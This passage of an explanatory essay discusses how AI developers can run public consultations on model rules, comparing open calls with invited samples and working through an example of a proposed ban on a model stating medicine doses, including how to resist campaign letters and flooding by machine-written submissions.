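The organiser of a consultation has more influence than most attackers could buy, because it chooses the questions, removes statements and decides how much agreement is enough. Huang and colleagues thought their 21 initial statements were unlikely to have affected the result much, because 275 remained after moderation. Gelauff considers such statements more important because they set the tone of a conversation. Testing either view would require repeating Anthropic's consultation with different initial statements, which has not been done.

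*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects more broadly that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives the company the final say. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would reduce a developer's control over the assembly's questions, but the organisers would still have to choose them.

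### What an open call can add

A sample measures common opinions well but can easily miss rare knowledge. If one person in 10,000 has a certain illness, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including anyone with it. An open call could reach thousands of these people, and one of them might point out that the model's usual advice is dangerous for people with the illness.

Open calls also reveal problems that the organiser did not think to ask about. OpenAI chose the prompts, so its participants could criticise the answers they saw but had no way to raise concerns about other kinds of conversation. Dai makes a similar case for studying what ChatGPT users post on Reddit, where they choose the topics.

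Random selection also raises a question of legitimacy, because a person affected by a rule may reasonably object if the draw leaves them no chance to comment. Accepting and reading their comment would answer that objection in a way that publishing the sample's demographics would not.

A developer can get the benefits of both methods by using an open call to collect reasons and a recruited sample to judge them. Austria did something similar in 2022. More than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations. Gelauff describes these as input for a national climate assembly that met over six weekends.

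### A worked example with 5,000 submissions

Take again the proposed rule that a model must never state a dose for any medicine. This time the developer receives 5,000 submissions, of which 3,900 are near-copies of a campaign letter supporting the rule. Staff read the other 1,100 and anything that people added to the letter. They find 52 distinct points.

Eight of these are factual claims, such as that the model confuses milligrams with millilitres. The developer tests those itself. Four more concern other products. The remaining 40 points go to 500 invited people, who first read the main arguments on each side. Each person rates 20 points chosen at random, so every point gets about 250 ratings. The margin of error is at most about six percentage points. Three of the results might look like this:

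| Point | Open submissions making it | Invited raters who agree |
|---|---|---|
| The model should never state a dose | 3,900 | 34% |
| It should state standard doses of common over-the-counter medicines | 210 | 71% |
| It should ask for a child's age and weight before stating a dose | 1 | 83% |

The developer should probably drop the complete ban and write a rule that combines the second and third points. Another 20,000 letters from the campaign would raise the first number in the table to 23,900 but would not change the ratings. Even if the campaign also controlled 5% of the invited raters, support for the ban would rise only from 34% to 37%.

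The first stage works much as it does at a US agency, but the invited sample then decides questions of value, which officials would decide at an agency. Mendelson's citizen jury would meet only after many comments had conflicted with an agency's plans. In this design, the developer consults a jury every time, so even a small campaign can get its argument heard.

An attacker's best option would be to submit many different points instead of many copies. If submissions written by a language model lengthened the list from 40 points to 400, each point would get only 25 ratings, and the margin of error would grow to about 20 percentage points. The developer could respond by first collecting ten ratings for each point and dropping those that three or fewer raters support. A point that 70% of the public supports would fail this test only about 1% of the time. If 60 points remained, the other 6,000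 ratings would add 100 to each and reduce the margin of error to about nine percentage points.

The staff who condense the submissions also have a lot of power. They might overlook the single comment about a child's weight, or merge it into a vaguer point about safety. The developer can make such mistakes easier to find by publishing a list of which point each submission went into and letting people challenge those decisions before the rating starts. It can also ask the sample to approve the final wording of the rule, a step that OpenAI's consultation left out.

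Finally, the developer must decide what to do with the result. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* describes an earlier exercise on AI risks in which OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", and includes OpenAI's response. A stronger commitment would state, before the rating begins, how much support a point needs to change the rule and what grounds the developer may give for refusing. Otherwise, the developer could treat 71% support as decisive only for changes it already wanted.
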